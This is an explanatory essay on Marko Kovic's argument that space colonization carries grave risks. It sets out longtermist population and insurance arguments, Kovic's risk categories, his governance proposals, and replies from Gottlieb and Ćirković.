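# Marko Kovic's "Risks of space colonization" and the longtermist case for settling space

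## Why longtermists value settling space

In *Risks of space colonization*, published in the journal *Futures*, independent researcher Marko Kovic (2021) argued that settling space could cause more harm than all the good that humanity's long-term future might hold. He also believes that settlement is humanity's best chance of surviving in the long run. His argument is therefore awkward for longtermists, many of whom want humanity to settle space for that same reason.

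### The basic concepts

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Long-term plans in ordinary politics cover a few decades, but Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad (2025), in *Essays on Longtermism*, mean thousands or even millions of years. Some philosophers defend strong longtermism, the view that what we do now matters above all for its effects on the far future. The moral premise behind this is fairly modest. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, hold that an event's moral importance does not depend on when it happens, so a person born in 100,000 years counts as much as a person alive now.

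Since nobody knows how the future will go, longtermists usually compare actions by their expected value. This is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a million lives has an expected value of a thousand lives, so by this measure it beats saving 900 lives for certain.

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential, for example through a collapse from which civilization never recovers. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth. An existential catastrophe need not involve such suffering. Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, notes that a sudden and total extinction would be an existential catastrophe but not a catastrophe of suffering for the people who died in it. He also imagines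 a world in which art, science and learning have vanished and nobody remembers them. This would be a terrible loss of potential, but the inhabitants may not suffer at all. If aliens enslaved humanity and kept everyone in constant agony, that would be both an existential catastrophe and a catastrophe of suffering.

### How many people the future could hold

Gottlieb borrows an estimate from the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries. If ten billion people live in each century, the total is 10¹⁷ lives. If civilization has only a 1% chance of lasting that long, the expected number is 10¹⁵, or more than 100,000 lives for every person alive today. This is a lower bound, since it leaves out lives in futures that end sooner. Elliott Thornley, in his *Summary* of the two philosophers' work, does the same calculation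 with a 0.1% chance and gets 10¹⁴.

If the danger were the same in every century, it would have to be about one in two million per century for civilization to have even a 1% chance of surviving ten million centuries. Toby Ord, whose estimate Gottlieb cites, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at one in six. Anyone who accepts both Ord's estimate and the 1% chance of survival must think that the danger will fall steeply at some point. The hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives this period is called the time of perils.

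In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare how many future lives there could be if people stay on Earth, settle the Solar System, or settle the whole Milky Way. They take the figures from Newberry, who estimated each scenario with and without digital life, meaning conscious minds that run on computers.

| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
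|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital life | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital life | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital life | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The Earth row is lower than Gottlieb's figure because it assumes that humanity lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species. Settlement raises both numbers in the product. A civilization spread over the Solar System could use more than two billion times as much sunlight as we do now, and one spread over many stars could outlive the Sun by trillions of years. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, Tarsney models settlers who move outward in every direction at a steady speed. They fill a sphere, so the resources within their reach grow with the cube of the time elapsed, increasing eightfold when the time doubles.

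These large scenarios dominate any calculation of expected value, even for someone who thinks them very unlikely. A 0.01% chance that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds 10³² to the expected number of lives, while a 50% chance that the future is empty only halves that number. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate of the expected number of lives. They also try 10¹⁸ and, for readers who assign zero probability to space settlement and digital life, 10¹⁴.

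Their asteroid example shows how much depends on which estimate of future lives is used. They estimate that $100 spent on malaria bednets saves 0.025 lives in the near term. The same $100 spent on finding the remaining large asteroids would add, in expectation, 0.00003 future lives on the Earthbound estimate, hundreds of times fewer than bednets save. On the estimate of 10¹⁸ future lives, it would add 0.3, twelve times as many as bednets save. A one-in-a-billion chance of settling the Solar System is enough to produce that estimate. Of the options for additional spending that they evaluate, only AI safety beats bednets on the Earthbound estimate.

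Tarsney finds that the case for longtermism looks robust if we maximize expected value and are willing to act on minuscule probabilities of enormous payoffs. On some plausible views of the world, however, the case depends heavily on those probabilities, so it may not persuade someone who refuses to let them govern a decision.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković arrived at a figure larger than any in the table. His *Forecast for the Next Eon* estimates that a century's delay in settling the Local Supercluster, the huge group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, would lose about 5 × 10⁴⁶ human lifetimes. During that delay, energy from its stars escapes that a sufficiently advanced civilization could have used for computation. Ćirković calculated how much information such a civilization could have processed with that energy, assuming it captured a tenth of the total, and divided the result by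 10²³ bits, an estimate of the complexity of one human being.

This figure is a count of potential lives lost for each century of delay, not a forecast of the supercluster's population, and it assumes that settlers will one day harness every galaxy there. Ćirković himself described such estimates as "notoriously difficult, speculative and on the very fringe" of well-founded science. Still, the figure is more than 10³⁶ times the ten billion lives that Earth supports in a century, so even an estimate many orders of magnitude smaller would suggest the same conclusion.

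"Expansionist longtermism" is a convenient label for the form of longtermism which holds that most of the future's value lies in settling space. Kovic does not use the term. *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (Greaves and Tarsney 2023) discusses "expansive longtermism", a different idea about how many of today's decisions, and how much of today's spending, should be based on effects on the far future.

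### Two arguments for settlement

The population argument follows from these numbers. If a good life is a good thing, then a future with vastly more good lives is vastly better, and only settlement can provide room for them. Greaves and Tarsney conclude that if humanity lived happily on Earth for hundreds of millions of years but never left, it would still have achieved only a tiny fraction of its potential. That future would therefore count as an existential catastrophe on the broad definition common in the literature.

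The insurance argument, as Gottlieb sets it out, is that settling space would make humanity more likely to survive. A disaster can drive humanity extinct, or permanently destroy civilization, only if it reaches every separate group of people. It is far less likely to reach them all if the groups are independent, so that a catastrophe in one need not cause a catastrophe in another. Settling space would make them independent.

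Having several independent settlements makes it less likely that humanity will lose them all. Suppose, for illustration, that each self-sufficient settlement has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given century, independently of the others. With two settlements, the chance of losing both in that century is one in 10,000, and with three, the chance of losing them all is one in a million. But if there is also a 1% chance of a disaster that would destroy every settlement, adding more settlements cannot reduce the total risk below 1%.

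The value of this insurance therefore depends on the disaster. An asteroid that hits Earth does nothing to Mars, but war, disease and tyranny can spread between planets. In a passage quoted in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Ord thinks such risks are somewhat correlated across planets, and that a few others, including artificial general intelligence that does not share human aims, are almost completely correlated. Gottlieb accepts this and replies that no one ever thought settlement would remove every existential risk. It removes the part of the risk that settlements do not share. A colony around another star would be safer from Earth's troubles than one on the Moon because it would be farther away.

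Kovic accepts both arguments. According to Valeria Alvarez's (2021) Spanish summary of *Risks of space colonization*, he thinks settlement is important because it could let more people enjoy a decent life and because it could reduce existential risks.

Both arguments need the premise that the added lives are good on balance. The population argument needs it because if the average life were bad, a settled galaxy would be far worse than an empty one. The insurance argument needs it too, at least for its astronomical stakes. Saving the people alive when disaster strikes may be reason enough to want insurance, but the further value of keeping humanity going for billions of years depends on what those years are like. When Greaves and MacAskill compare survival with extinction, they explicitly assume that people on average have lives of "significantly positive welfare." Tarsney allows for either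 possibility, writing that the far future has enormous potential for "value or disvalue."

The longtermist case also assumes that bringing a good life into existence makes the world better. Philosophers who hold strict person-affecting views deny this. They think that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone, and a person who never exists misses nothing. Gottlieb finds the strict view implausible. He argues that a moderate version, which gives some weight to extra good lives but less than to improving the lives of people already here, would still leave an astronomical amount at stake once there are 10¹⁵ lives to count. The arithmetic seems right, provided the discount is not extreme. But it leaves open whether those lives will be good and how much weight suffering deserves against happiness, and Kovic disagrees with the optimists on these points.

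### Why safety matters more than speed

Numbers like Ćirković's seem like a reason to settle space quickly, and he took them as one. He warned that humanity might already have lost a substantial share of its possible future by being too conservative about settlement. The philosopher Nick Bostrom considered similar numbers in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) and reached a different conclusion.

Bostrom began by estimating how many lives are lost when settlement is delayed. He mentioned the figure of 10⁴⁶ but would not rely on it, because it assumes uses of energy far beyond any known technology. His own estimate assumed that the supercluster has 10¹³ stars, that each could power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and that a human mind needs about 10¹⁷. That is enough for 10³⁸ minds, so each century of delay forfeits roughly 10³⁸ lives. For readers who doubt that computers can be conscious, he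 also estimated that the supercluster could support 10²³ biological people at one time, with ten billion around each star.

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should put reducing existential risk ahead of hurrying to end this waste, because it matters most that settlement eventually happens. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything we do now might bring settlement forward by years or decades. If a settled future would last a billion years, a one-year delay would lose about a billionth of its value, while extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore save a hundredth of that value in expectation, as much as a delay of ten million years would lose. Bostrom, with longer-lived galaxies in mind, wrote that such a reduction was worth a delay of more than ten million years. He allowed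 that speed matters more to anyone who cares only about people who already exist, since those people gain nothing from technology that arrives after their deaths.

An expansionist longtermist can therefore believe that nearly all the value of the future lies beyond Earth and still want humanity to settle space slowly.

Greaves and Tarsney remark that Bostrom gave "only minimal argument" for ranking probability above speed. They point out that the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of reach every year, so a late start reduces how much humanity can ever settle. This would overturn Bostrom's ranking only if the yearly loss were large compared with the reductions in risk that people can actually achieve. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for pandemics give some idea of the margin. They put the chance of extinction from a pandemic in the next century at about 1 in 22,000 and suppose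 that $250 billion spent on health systems would cut it by a hundredth. By Bostrom's weighting of risk against delay, even that reduction of less than one in two million would justify a delay of some 450 years.

Ćirković has a better reply. He argues that delay is itself dangerous, because a civilization confined to one planet is more exposed to existential risks than one spread over many. If he is right, settling space sooner is sometimes safer, and the question becomes how soon settlement would begin to protect anyone. Gottlieb cites an estimate that a Martian colony able to feed a million people would take at least a hundred years to establish, so a project begun today would offer little protection from the dangers of the next few decades. Gottlieb also notes that the argument that settlement protects humanity does not require an immediate start. Humanity might do better to wait until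 it is a little wiser and the journey is cheaper.

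## What Kovic argues

If settlement can wait centuries with so little loss, humanity has time to ask what harm it might do. Kovic gives a preliminary overview of the dangers, some of which he thinks could outweigh the possible benefits by orders of magnitude.

According to Valeria Alvarez's Spanish summary, which follows the article section by section, Kovic starts by conceding that settling space carries many real risks that are minimal next to the benefits, and a few that could be large enough to put the value of the whole project in doubt. He calls the latter grave risks and sorts them by severity and by cause.

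### How he classifies the risks

Kovic divides grave risks into global catastrophic risks, which would cause enormous suffering but leave humanity in existence, and existential risks, which threaten that existence directly. In practice he uses "existential" more broadly, because he also counts a future in which humanity spreads through space and lives badly as a moral failure on an existential scale. This usage is closer to the idea of permanently losing humanity's potential.

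Kovic sorts risks by cause, according to whether settlement worsens an existing danger or creates a new one. Prioritization risks arise because settling space displaces work on existing dangers or speeds up new ones. Aberration risks are unprecedented moral harms that settlers cause inadvertently. Conflict risks come from hostile actors once people live in space, and have many historical precedents.

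Kovic argues that existential risks deserve attention, though some critics doubt this. They object that humanity has never experienced an existential catastrophe, and that worrying about one resembles Pascal's wager, in which the bare possibility of a huge loss justifies any precaution. Kovic replies that survivors can only look back on a past in which they survived, so they may underestimate the danger. He also argues that the low probabilities critics have in mind apply mostly to natural disasters such as asteroid strikes, while technology keeps adding human-made dangers. Finally, he notes that many other species have died out, but this shows only that extinction is possible, which few people deny. The point about technology matters more because it gives a reason to think that the probability is not minuscule.

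### Prioritization risks

The moral purpose of settling space is to create a better future for everyone, and Kovic thinks reducing existing dangers may do that more effectively. Governments have limited budgets, and they cannot use the same money for settlement and for preventing extinction. His reasoning resembles Bostrom's ranking of safety above speed, since preventing extinction also keeps later settlement possible.

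He also considers it very unlikely that colonies will reduce existential risk, though he sees settlement as humanity's best chance of long-term survival. The two claims are consistent if colonies protect humanity only after they can support themselves, and if the worst dangers arrive before then.

Kovic extends the argument to global catastrophes, but only those bad enough to justify a delay. Here he disagrees with anyone who simply counts future lives. Bostrom estimates that each century of delay loses 10³⁸ lives, which is more than 10²⁸ lives per second. By that measure, preventing a catastrophe that killed billions of people but left humanity able to recover would not justify delaying settlement by even one second. Kovic's conclusion therefore needs another premise. He might hold that suffering matters more than lives that never begin, or that a global catastrophe makes later extinction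 more likely.

Settlement could also bring new dangers sooner. Permanent homes in space require faster technological progress, which also produces human-made existential risks that could strike the colonies as well as Earth. Kovic adds that the more risks humanity faces, the harder it becomes to deal with them in time. Suppose scientists will invent a new weapon in 30 years and governments need 40 years to learn to control it. The world then faces ten dangerous years. If a settlement program brings the invention forward by a decade and governments learn no faster, the dangerous period grows to twenty years.

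How much this matters depends on the kind of technology involved. Better life support for a Martian greenhouse threatens nobody, while faster scientific progress in general would bring forward both protective and dangerous inventions. The argument is strongest if the dangers grow faster than the protections.

### Aberration risks

The case for settlement assumes that people in space will live well. Kovic thinks life in the colonies could be miserable, at least for a time, and he connects this with two problems that the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous. *Space ectogenesis* (Edwards 2021) describes one of Kovic's cases, in which millions of people suffer from genetic illnesses. Edwards himself adds that people in sealed habitats would always have to worry about air, food and water.

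In one possible future, ten billion people live well on Earth, two billion on Venus have chronic respiratory illness, and 500,000 on Mars are worse off still. Suppose each person on Earth has a welfare score of 10 and each person on Venus a score of 1, where any score above zero means a life worth living. Mars has too few people to affect the totals noticeably. Adding Venus raises total welfare from 100 billion to 102 billion, but average welfare falls from 10 to about 8.5 and one person in six is sick.

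Someone who judges futures by total welfare must say that the settled future is better, because a large enough population of people like the Venusians has more total welfare than any smaller population, however happy. Parfit called this result the repugnant conclusion. Founding a colony in which billions of people struggle to breathe looks wrong, even though Parfit's non-identity problem makes it hard to say whom the settlers' ancestors have wronged. The people born on Venus would never have existed if nobody had settled it, so settlement has not made them worse off.

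Kovic describes the danger as a gradual erosion of happiness. Without any single disaster, each new colony may seem acceptable by itself while life across the whole civilization gets worse. Those who judge by total welfare need not agree that this would be bad. Gottlieb, for one, does not reject their view because of the repugnant conclusion, since every theory of population ethics has some consequence that people find hard to believe. But on any of these theories, healthy settlers would be better off than sick ones, so illness on Venus would still be a reason to wait for better medicine.

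Settlers could also destroy alien life. Kovic thinks any life humans meet on other planets will probably be microbial and unable to feel anything. Gottlieb argues that beings without consciousness have no welfare, so killing them does not in itself make anyone worse off. Kovic's concern is that such life might evolve into conscious beings, as Earth's microbes did over billions of years, and that settlers who sterilized a planet could prevent this. Whether that is a loss depends on whether it matters that good lives come into existence, a premise longtermists already use when they count human lives. A longtermist who accepts this premise for humans would need a reason to reject it for aliens.

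The most severe aberration risk is astronomical suffering, or s-risk. Kovic regards it as more uncertain than other existential risks but worse, since it endangers other species as well as humanity. Settlers might cause it by creating ecosystems on many barren planets and filling them with animals that starve, sicken or die young. Simulations are another possible cause, because if computers can run conscious minds, they can also run very large numbers of minds that suffer. Greaves and MacAskill's table allows for 10³⁴ digital lives per century in a settled Milky Way. If only one in a billion were wretched, that would be 10²⁵ wretched lives per century, as many as the table gives for all the biological people in a settled galaxy.

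Some of the harm Kovic describes would come from inaction. He holds that people who know about a moral problem and can solve it have no excuse for leaving it alone. Settlers might find alien creatures in distress and ignore them, or never look because they assumed none existed. This is the weakest entry on his list of settlement risks, because the aliens would suffer whether or not humans came. The possibility of alien suffering gives some reason to go, provided that the settlers would help any creatures they found in distress.

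### Conflict risks

A new colony will depend on Earth for a long time. Kovic expects that it may want independence once it can feed, defend and govern itself. If Earth refuses, the dispute could become a war, and new weapons could make it deadlier than any in history. According to an article in The Space Review, settlers could peacefully seek the kind of autonomy under national law that many countries already give their states or territories, which handle most functions other than defense and foreign policy. Full sovereignty would be harder to obtain, so secession remains a plausible cause of war.

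Kovic argues that "reactionary colonies" could form if most of humanity improved morally and some groups rejected the new standards. Extremists who could not impose their views on Earth might found their own society elsewhere, and Edwards gives a breakaway religious group as an example. Its people would suffer needlessly. Such a colony might also create aberration risks, for instance by permitting cruelty toward digital minds even if everyone else had outlawed it. Neighboring states on Earth can put pressure on an abusive government, but they would have much less influence over a colony that did not need to trade with them.

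Kovic argues that war between colonies can begin among ordinary people, without extremists, when their societies have grown apart. Colonies without good communication and transport will develop different cultures, political systems and moral values, and their inhabitants will come to prefer their own people and institutions. As relations deteriorate, they may begin to see other colonies as threats. Their technology would make a war extraordinarily destructive, and Kovic believes it could produce astronomical suffering.

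Distance makes each of these steps more likely. A radio signal takes between about three and 22 minutes to travel from Earth to Mars, which is too long for live conversation but short enough for diplomacy. The nearest star is more than four light-years away, so a government there would wait over eight years for Earth to answer a question. By then the officials who asked might have left office, and the accusation or troop movement that prompted the question would be more than eight years in the past.

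*Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* (2026) makes a similar argument without Kovic's classification. Settlers around another star would have no obligation to stay in contact, and their ideology and technology could drift away from those of the home system. The danger grows with time and with each new split. The paper concludes that the risk from this fragmentation would outweigh the astronomical risks that migration was meant to escape.

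Different values do not start wars without suspicion, and many neighbors on Earth disagree peacefully. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* explains this suspicion with the security dilemma, a concept from international relations. One side arms itself because it cannot be sure the other is peaceful. The other side cannot tell whether those arms are for defense, so it arms too, which seems to confirm the first side's fear. Inspectors and spies can sometimes break this cycle on Earth, but their reports from another star would be years out of date when they arrived.

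The number of pairs of colonies that could fight each other also grows faster than the number of colonies. Ten colonies form 45 pairs, and a thousand form 499,500. This complicates the argument that settling space insures humanity against extinction. A civilization of a thousand colonies might be almost impossible to wipe out and still have wars somewhere most of the time. Someone who cares mainly about extinction would accept that trade-off more readily than someone who gives extra weight to suffering.

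In Kovic's scenario, colonies could be too far apart to talk properly yet close enough to fight. These two conditions are in some tension, and Edwards thinks that colonies around different stars would have little to fear from each other for this reason. The scenario is more plausible if attacking is easier than visiting, since a missile or a self-replicating machine needs to make the journey only once and needs no life support.

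The remaining conflict risk is a hostile alien intelligence, whether biological or artificial. Kovic thinks such beings are rare but extremely dangerous, because great intelligence does not guarantee concern for other species. Humans could do little except avoid contact or agree in advance on what to do if hostilities began. Settlement presumably raises this risk by making humanity easier to notice and more likely to enter someone else's territory.

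### Why he calls for governance

In the published abstract, Kovic says that humanity has an obligation to reduce the risks of settling space and make settlement as safe as possible. Gottlieb groups him with authors who conclude that settling space would be "on balance, a terrible idea," which goes further than the abstract does.

His reason is a moral one. Kovic arranges the forms of utilitarianism on a scale according to how they weigh happiness against suffering:

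| Form | Negative version | Positive version |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Only suffering counts | Only happiness counts |
| Threshold | No amount of happiness can make up for some suffering | No amount of suffering can outweigh some happiness |
| Weak | Both count, but suffering counts for more | Both count, but happiness counts for more |

Kovic favors weak negative utilitarianism. On the strong negative view, an empty universe is at least as good as any inhabited one, so there is no point in settling space to create happy lives. On the strong positive view, the suffering of settlers does not matter. The weak negative view lies between these extremes, allowing settlement to be immensely valuable but setting a higher standard for how well settlers must live.

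This changes the result for the planets described above. If each person on Earth has 12 units of happiness and 2 of suffering, and each person on Venus has 5 of happiness and 4 of suffering, their net scores are still 10 and 1. But if each unit of suffering counts twice, a life on Earth scores 8 and a life on Venus scores −3. Settling Venus then lowers the total from 80 billion to 74 billion, instead of raising it by 2 billion as before. If doctors could halve the suffering on Venus, each life there would score 1 and settlement would again raise the total. Kovic argues that settling space is worthwhile only if people work to reduce its risks.

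Weak negative utilitarianism would support a ban on space colonization if nobody could reduce the risks and the expected suffering outweighed the expected happiness. A harm a thousand times as great as the possible good outweighs it in expectation only if the harm is more than a thousandth as likely as the good. Giving suffering twice the weight lowers that threshold to one two-thousandth. Kovic's recommendation therefore depends on how likely the harms are and whether anyone can reduce them, as well as on his moral premise and the size of the harms.

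Although people predict the future badly, Kovic is cautiously hopeful that measures adopted in the near term can still improve the distant future. He thinks these measures work better the sooner they begin, and he considers governance the best tool available today.

In a 2020 preprint of the article, Kovic gave a more practical reason for choosing governance. He wrote that whether settlement does more good than harm is probably irrelevant in practice, because governments and companies are already working toward it. He thought it unrealistic to expect the world to ban all such activity, whatever philosophers might eventually agree on. This is a strong argument against relying on a ban, but the philosophical question still matters because the answer affects how quickly governments should proceed and how much they should spend. The preprint also used different names for two of his categories,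 calling aberration risks "inadvertent moral catastrophes" and conflict risks "security risks."

### What he wants from new rules

The main existing agreement is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. Kovic considers it a great advance for its time, but he thinks its provisions have eroded and now leave gaps that encourage countries to pursue their own ambitions. He had already warned in a magazine essay, *Rules in space* (Kovic, 2018), that settling space without a legal framework could have catastrophic consequences.

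Futurism's *Four legal challenges to resolve before settling on Mars* summarizes the questions he posed there. The first is whether single nations, international coalitions or corporations may found settlements. Second, settlers will need their own legal system, because astronauts currently live under the laws of their home countries and an investigator from Earth might take months to reach a murder scene on Mars. Governments must also decide when, if ever, a colony may become independent, and how settlements should deal with Earth and with one another. The last two questions correspond closely to wars of secession and wars between colonies. Kovic's later article treats astronomical suffering as one of the gravest dangers, but none of the four questions deals directly with wild animals or suffering digital minds.

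According to Futurism, Kovic also said in the essay that the treaty would stop the United States, Russia or China from colonizing Mars, but not a private company such as SpaceX. This overstates companies' freedom, because Article VI of the treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space and requires states to authorize and supervise it. But the treaty leaves many questions about permanent communities open, and *Tomorrow for which we are not prepared* (2025) still called for a robust regulatory framework for them.

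The article contains general principles more than draft laws. Kovic wants a legal framework that leaves Cold War rivalries behind. He wants governments to make it a high international priority and to involve the people developing the technology. He also wants the rules to be provisional and easy to change, because the long-term future is so uncertain.

In the preprint, Kovic was more confident about the goal. He proposed starting from the best long-term future and working backward to the rules that would lead there, arguing that people can identify the general course of successful settlement in advance. The rules can still be provisional if the goal stays fixed. But people with different values would choose different goals, and Kovic expects values to diverge once colonies are far apart.

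### Irreversible harm

Kovic says that aberration risks could cause irreversible harm. For example, a species that settlers have wiped out will not return. At the end of the abstract, he also doubts that governments can establish meaningful governance soon and "before it is too late," given how little progress they have made in recent decades. Together, these points can seem like a warning that settlement would take away humanity's ability to correct its mistakes.

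Neither remark is a separate theory of lost control, and Kovic does not list losing the ability to correct course among his categories. One could build such an argument from his account of distant colonies. Once a colony is self-sufficient and radio messages take years to reach it, Earth can no longer make it accept a new rule, so rules that governments meant to be provisional may stay as they were when the settlers left. This would strengthen his case for early action, because the time when everyone could still agree to change the rules would end well before the colonies became dangerous.

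## How defenders of space settlement reply

Three authors answer Kovic by name, and only one of them argues as a longtermist. Gottlieb works within a longtermist framework, without endorsing strong longtermism, and tentatively favors settlement. Ćirković (2022), in *The nutshell kings*, attacks a wide range of critics, including Kovic. He cares about the far future as much as any longtermist, but he does not think settlement needs to be justified by its consequences. Edwards uses Kovic's three categories to defend an unusual kind of colony, and assumes that the long-term survival of humans and other Earth life is a worthwhile goal. Other replies are directed at Émile Torres and Daniel Deudney, who made similar arguments before Kovic's article came out.

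Defenders disagree with these critics about how much suffering would outweigh the good of a settled future, whether distant colonies would fight, and whether anyone could undo the colonists' mistakes.

### How much suffering would outweigh the good

Ćirković objects that Kovic and Torres rest their case on negative utilitarianism, which he calls "very much a minority view." He argues that deontologists, virtue ethicists and positive utilitarians need not accept it, and he thinks it dishonest to play this down. He compares letting negative utilitarians set the standard for settling space to letting Mormons or Sikhs set everyone's religious duties.

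Kovic favors only a weak form of negative utilitarianism, which gives suffering extra weight. Many people who reject utilitarianism would also rather prevent an hour of agony than provide an hour of pleasure. His central claim doesn't need that premise, because he thinks the harms could be orders of magnitude larger than the good. If a settled future contained a million units of happiness and a hundred million units of suffering, someone who weighed the two equally would still call it a disaster. Even if Kovic had reached that hundredfold gap by counting suffering double, equal weights would leave a fiftyfold gap.

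Ćirković makes a stronger point when he calls these arguments speculative. A critic who gives no probability for an enormous harm has not shown that settlement is bad in expectation. But Ćirković's own estimate of the lives lost through delay has the same weakness.

Before Kovic's article appeared, Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, made a related objection to Torres, who had imagined planet-sized computers simulating billions of minds in agony. Ćirković replied that Torres left out the happy simulations, which he thought would balance the agony even on the moral theories most averse to suffering. That is false of strong negative utilitarianism, which gives happiness no weight. On Kovic's weaker view the objection is fair, and anyone who counts the suffering digital minds should count the happy ones too. Ćirković also pointed out that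 if humans stay on Earth and die out, wild animals will go on suffering. That favors settlement only if settlers would relieve such suffering instead of spreading it to new planets.

Gottlieb uses two quantities from David Althaus to separate the moral question from the factual one. The n-rate is the number of units of good needed to make up for one unit of bad. The e-ratio is the number of units of good that a person expects the future to contain for each unit of bad. If G is the expected good, B the expected bad and n the n-rate, the future is worth G − nB, which is positive when the e-ratio, G/B, is greater than n.

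Althaus suggests finding one's n-rate by imagining a world in which 100 people suffer extremely and everyone else lives in a utopia, and asking how many happy people it would take to make that world worth creating. Someone who answers 10,000 has an n-rate of 100 happy people for each one who suffers. People whose e-ratio is higher than their n-rate should concentrate on preventing extinction, and others should concentrate on making the future better. Gottlieb accepts that someone whose n-rate is far higher than their e-ratio should oppose settlement if it would make suffering worse, even if it reduces the risk of extinction.

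A hypothetical case shows how the same facts can support opposite conclusions. Two billion people settle a planet. One billion have a welfare of +3, and the other billion have a welfare of −1, meaning their lives are not worth living.

| Weight given to suffering | Happy billion | Unhappy billion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | +3 billion | −1 billion | +2 billion |
| Double | +3 billion | −2 billion | +1 billion |
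| Fourfold | +3 billion | −4 billion | −1 billion |

The e-ratio here is three to one, so the colony makes the world worse only if suffering gets more than three times the weight of happiness. A weak negative utilitarian could judge the colony good or bad, depending on the weight they give suffering. But if each person in the unhappy half had a welfare of −300, the total would be −297 billion even with equal weights, and condemning the colony would require no special moral premise.

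Gottlieb himself considers weak negative utilitarianism the most plausible version of the theory, so he and Kovic disagree mainly about the facts. Gottlieb expects a high e-ratio because much suffering is a by-product of getting something cheaply, and better technology could supply the same thing without the suffering. People keep animals in factory farms because they like meat, not because they enjoy cruelty. Raising cattle in a space colony would be impractical, so settlers would have a strong reason to perfect meat grown from cells.

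This seems plausible for meat, but Gottlieb admits that it covers only one kind of suffering. Factory farming is also a technology that people adopted for its efficiency, so technical progress can cause suffering as well as remove it. If conscious digital workers were cheaper than unconscious ones, the same economic pressure could increase suffering.

Gottlieb replies directly to Kovic about the sick colonists of Venus and Mars. He argues that as long as their lives are worth living, a future that includes them is better according to most reasonable moral theories. The main exceptions are strict person-affecting views and the view that the best future has the highest average welfare. Gottlieb notes that judging by the average has an absurd consequence of its own, because it implies that adding a few people in misery can be better than adding many people who are moderately happy.

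The reply works for colonists who are ill but still glad to be alive, but not for the billion unhappy settlers in the invented case or the tortured minds and starving animals that worry Kovic most. Gottlieb partly avoids those cases through his definition of astronomical suffering. He reasons that any larger population will contain more suffering, so he counts a future as a catastrophe of suffering only if lives in it are, on the whole, vastly worse than they would otherwise have been. On that definition, a galaxy of happy people with trillions of torture victims among them might not qualify. Someone who thinks the victims' suffering outweighs the others' happiness will reject the definition.

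### Whether distant colonies would fight

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, then publishing as Phil Torres, wrote the 2018 Nautilus essay that applies the security dilemma to space. Torres expects settlers to diverge biologically as well as culturally. New environments would slowly produce new species, and people who redesigned their bodies and brains would diverge much faster. Eventually one species might doubt that another was conscious and see no reason to spare it. The security dilemma would be especially hard for such species to escape.

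The two familiar ways out of this trap are a government that keeps the peace by force, as Thomas Hobbes argued, and deterrence, in which rivals threaten to retaliate. Torres thinks neither would work between stars. A ship traveling at a quarter of the speed of light would need about 80 years to reach the star Gliese 581, which is far too slow for a police force. Deterrence fails if the victim cannot tell which of billions of civilizations attacked, or does not survive to strike back. A frightened civilization might therefore decide to attack first.

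Ćirković replies that Torres attributes the instincts of biological humans to beings who will no longer have them. Aggression and territoriality came from natural selection, and he expects minds that no longer reproduce biologically to lose them. This does not answer the security dilemma, in which peaceful beings attack out of fear. A digital mind with no territorial instinct could still conclude that striking first was its safest option.

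His military argument is better. An invader would have to carry everything across light-years, while the defenders had the resources of a whole planetary system and could destroy those resources if they were about to lose. Nobody would need to fight for plunder, because the galaxy has billions of undefended stars. A movement that wanted to spread its beliefs could broadcast them far more easily than it could send an army. If defense is that much easier than attack, neighbors have less to fear from each other and less reason to strike first. But an attacker who only wants to eliminate a threat does not need to capture anything, so the defenders' advantage is smaller in the case that Torres describes.

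Ćirković also dismisses Torres's suggestion that future weapons might destroy whole galaxies. He calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, more than the entire mass of 3,000 Suns would release if converted into energy. The destruction would take tens of millions of years, which gives the enemy time to prepare. This is a good reason to ignore such weapons, although settlers could do terrible damage with redirected asteroids.

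Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), which supports expansion and does not mention Kovic, points out that outsiders might be unable to stop a well-defended colony from causing suffering on an astronomical scale. Ćirković's best argument against interstellar war, that colonies would be easy to defend, therefore makes Kovic's worry about cruel colonies more serious.

Ćirković also objects that people will diverge on Earth too, where enemies are much easier to reach. Anyone who thinks diversity leads to war would have to suppress it on Earth as well, which Ćirković finds repugnant because so many of history's worst atrocities came from attempts to impose uniformity. This is a serious problem for anyone who proposes a single government for all of space, but less so for Kovic, who wants rules for settlement and does not ask colonies to be alike.

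The political scientist Daniel Deudney made a broader case against settlement in *Dark Skies* (2020), the book that inspired Torres's paper. He does not oppose all activity in space. Crawford, in *Brightening the Skies*, notes that Deudney supports arms control, protection from asteroids and more space science. As Gottlieb summarizes them, Deudney's six dangers are:

- more violent wars;
- natural threats, such as asteroids, that people learn to use as weapons;
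- looser controls on dangerous technology;
- totalitarian government;
- the division of humanity into mutually alien species;
- hazards that nobody has yet foreseen.

Gottlieb usually answers by asking how much of each danger would exist without space settlement. He argues that people will probably modify their bodies whether or not they leave Earth, and that remote laboratories in space might make research on such changes safer. He concedes that war between worlds with very different values may be a real problem.

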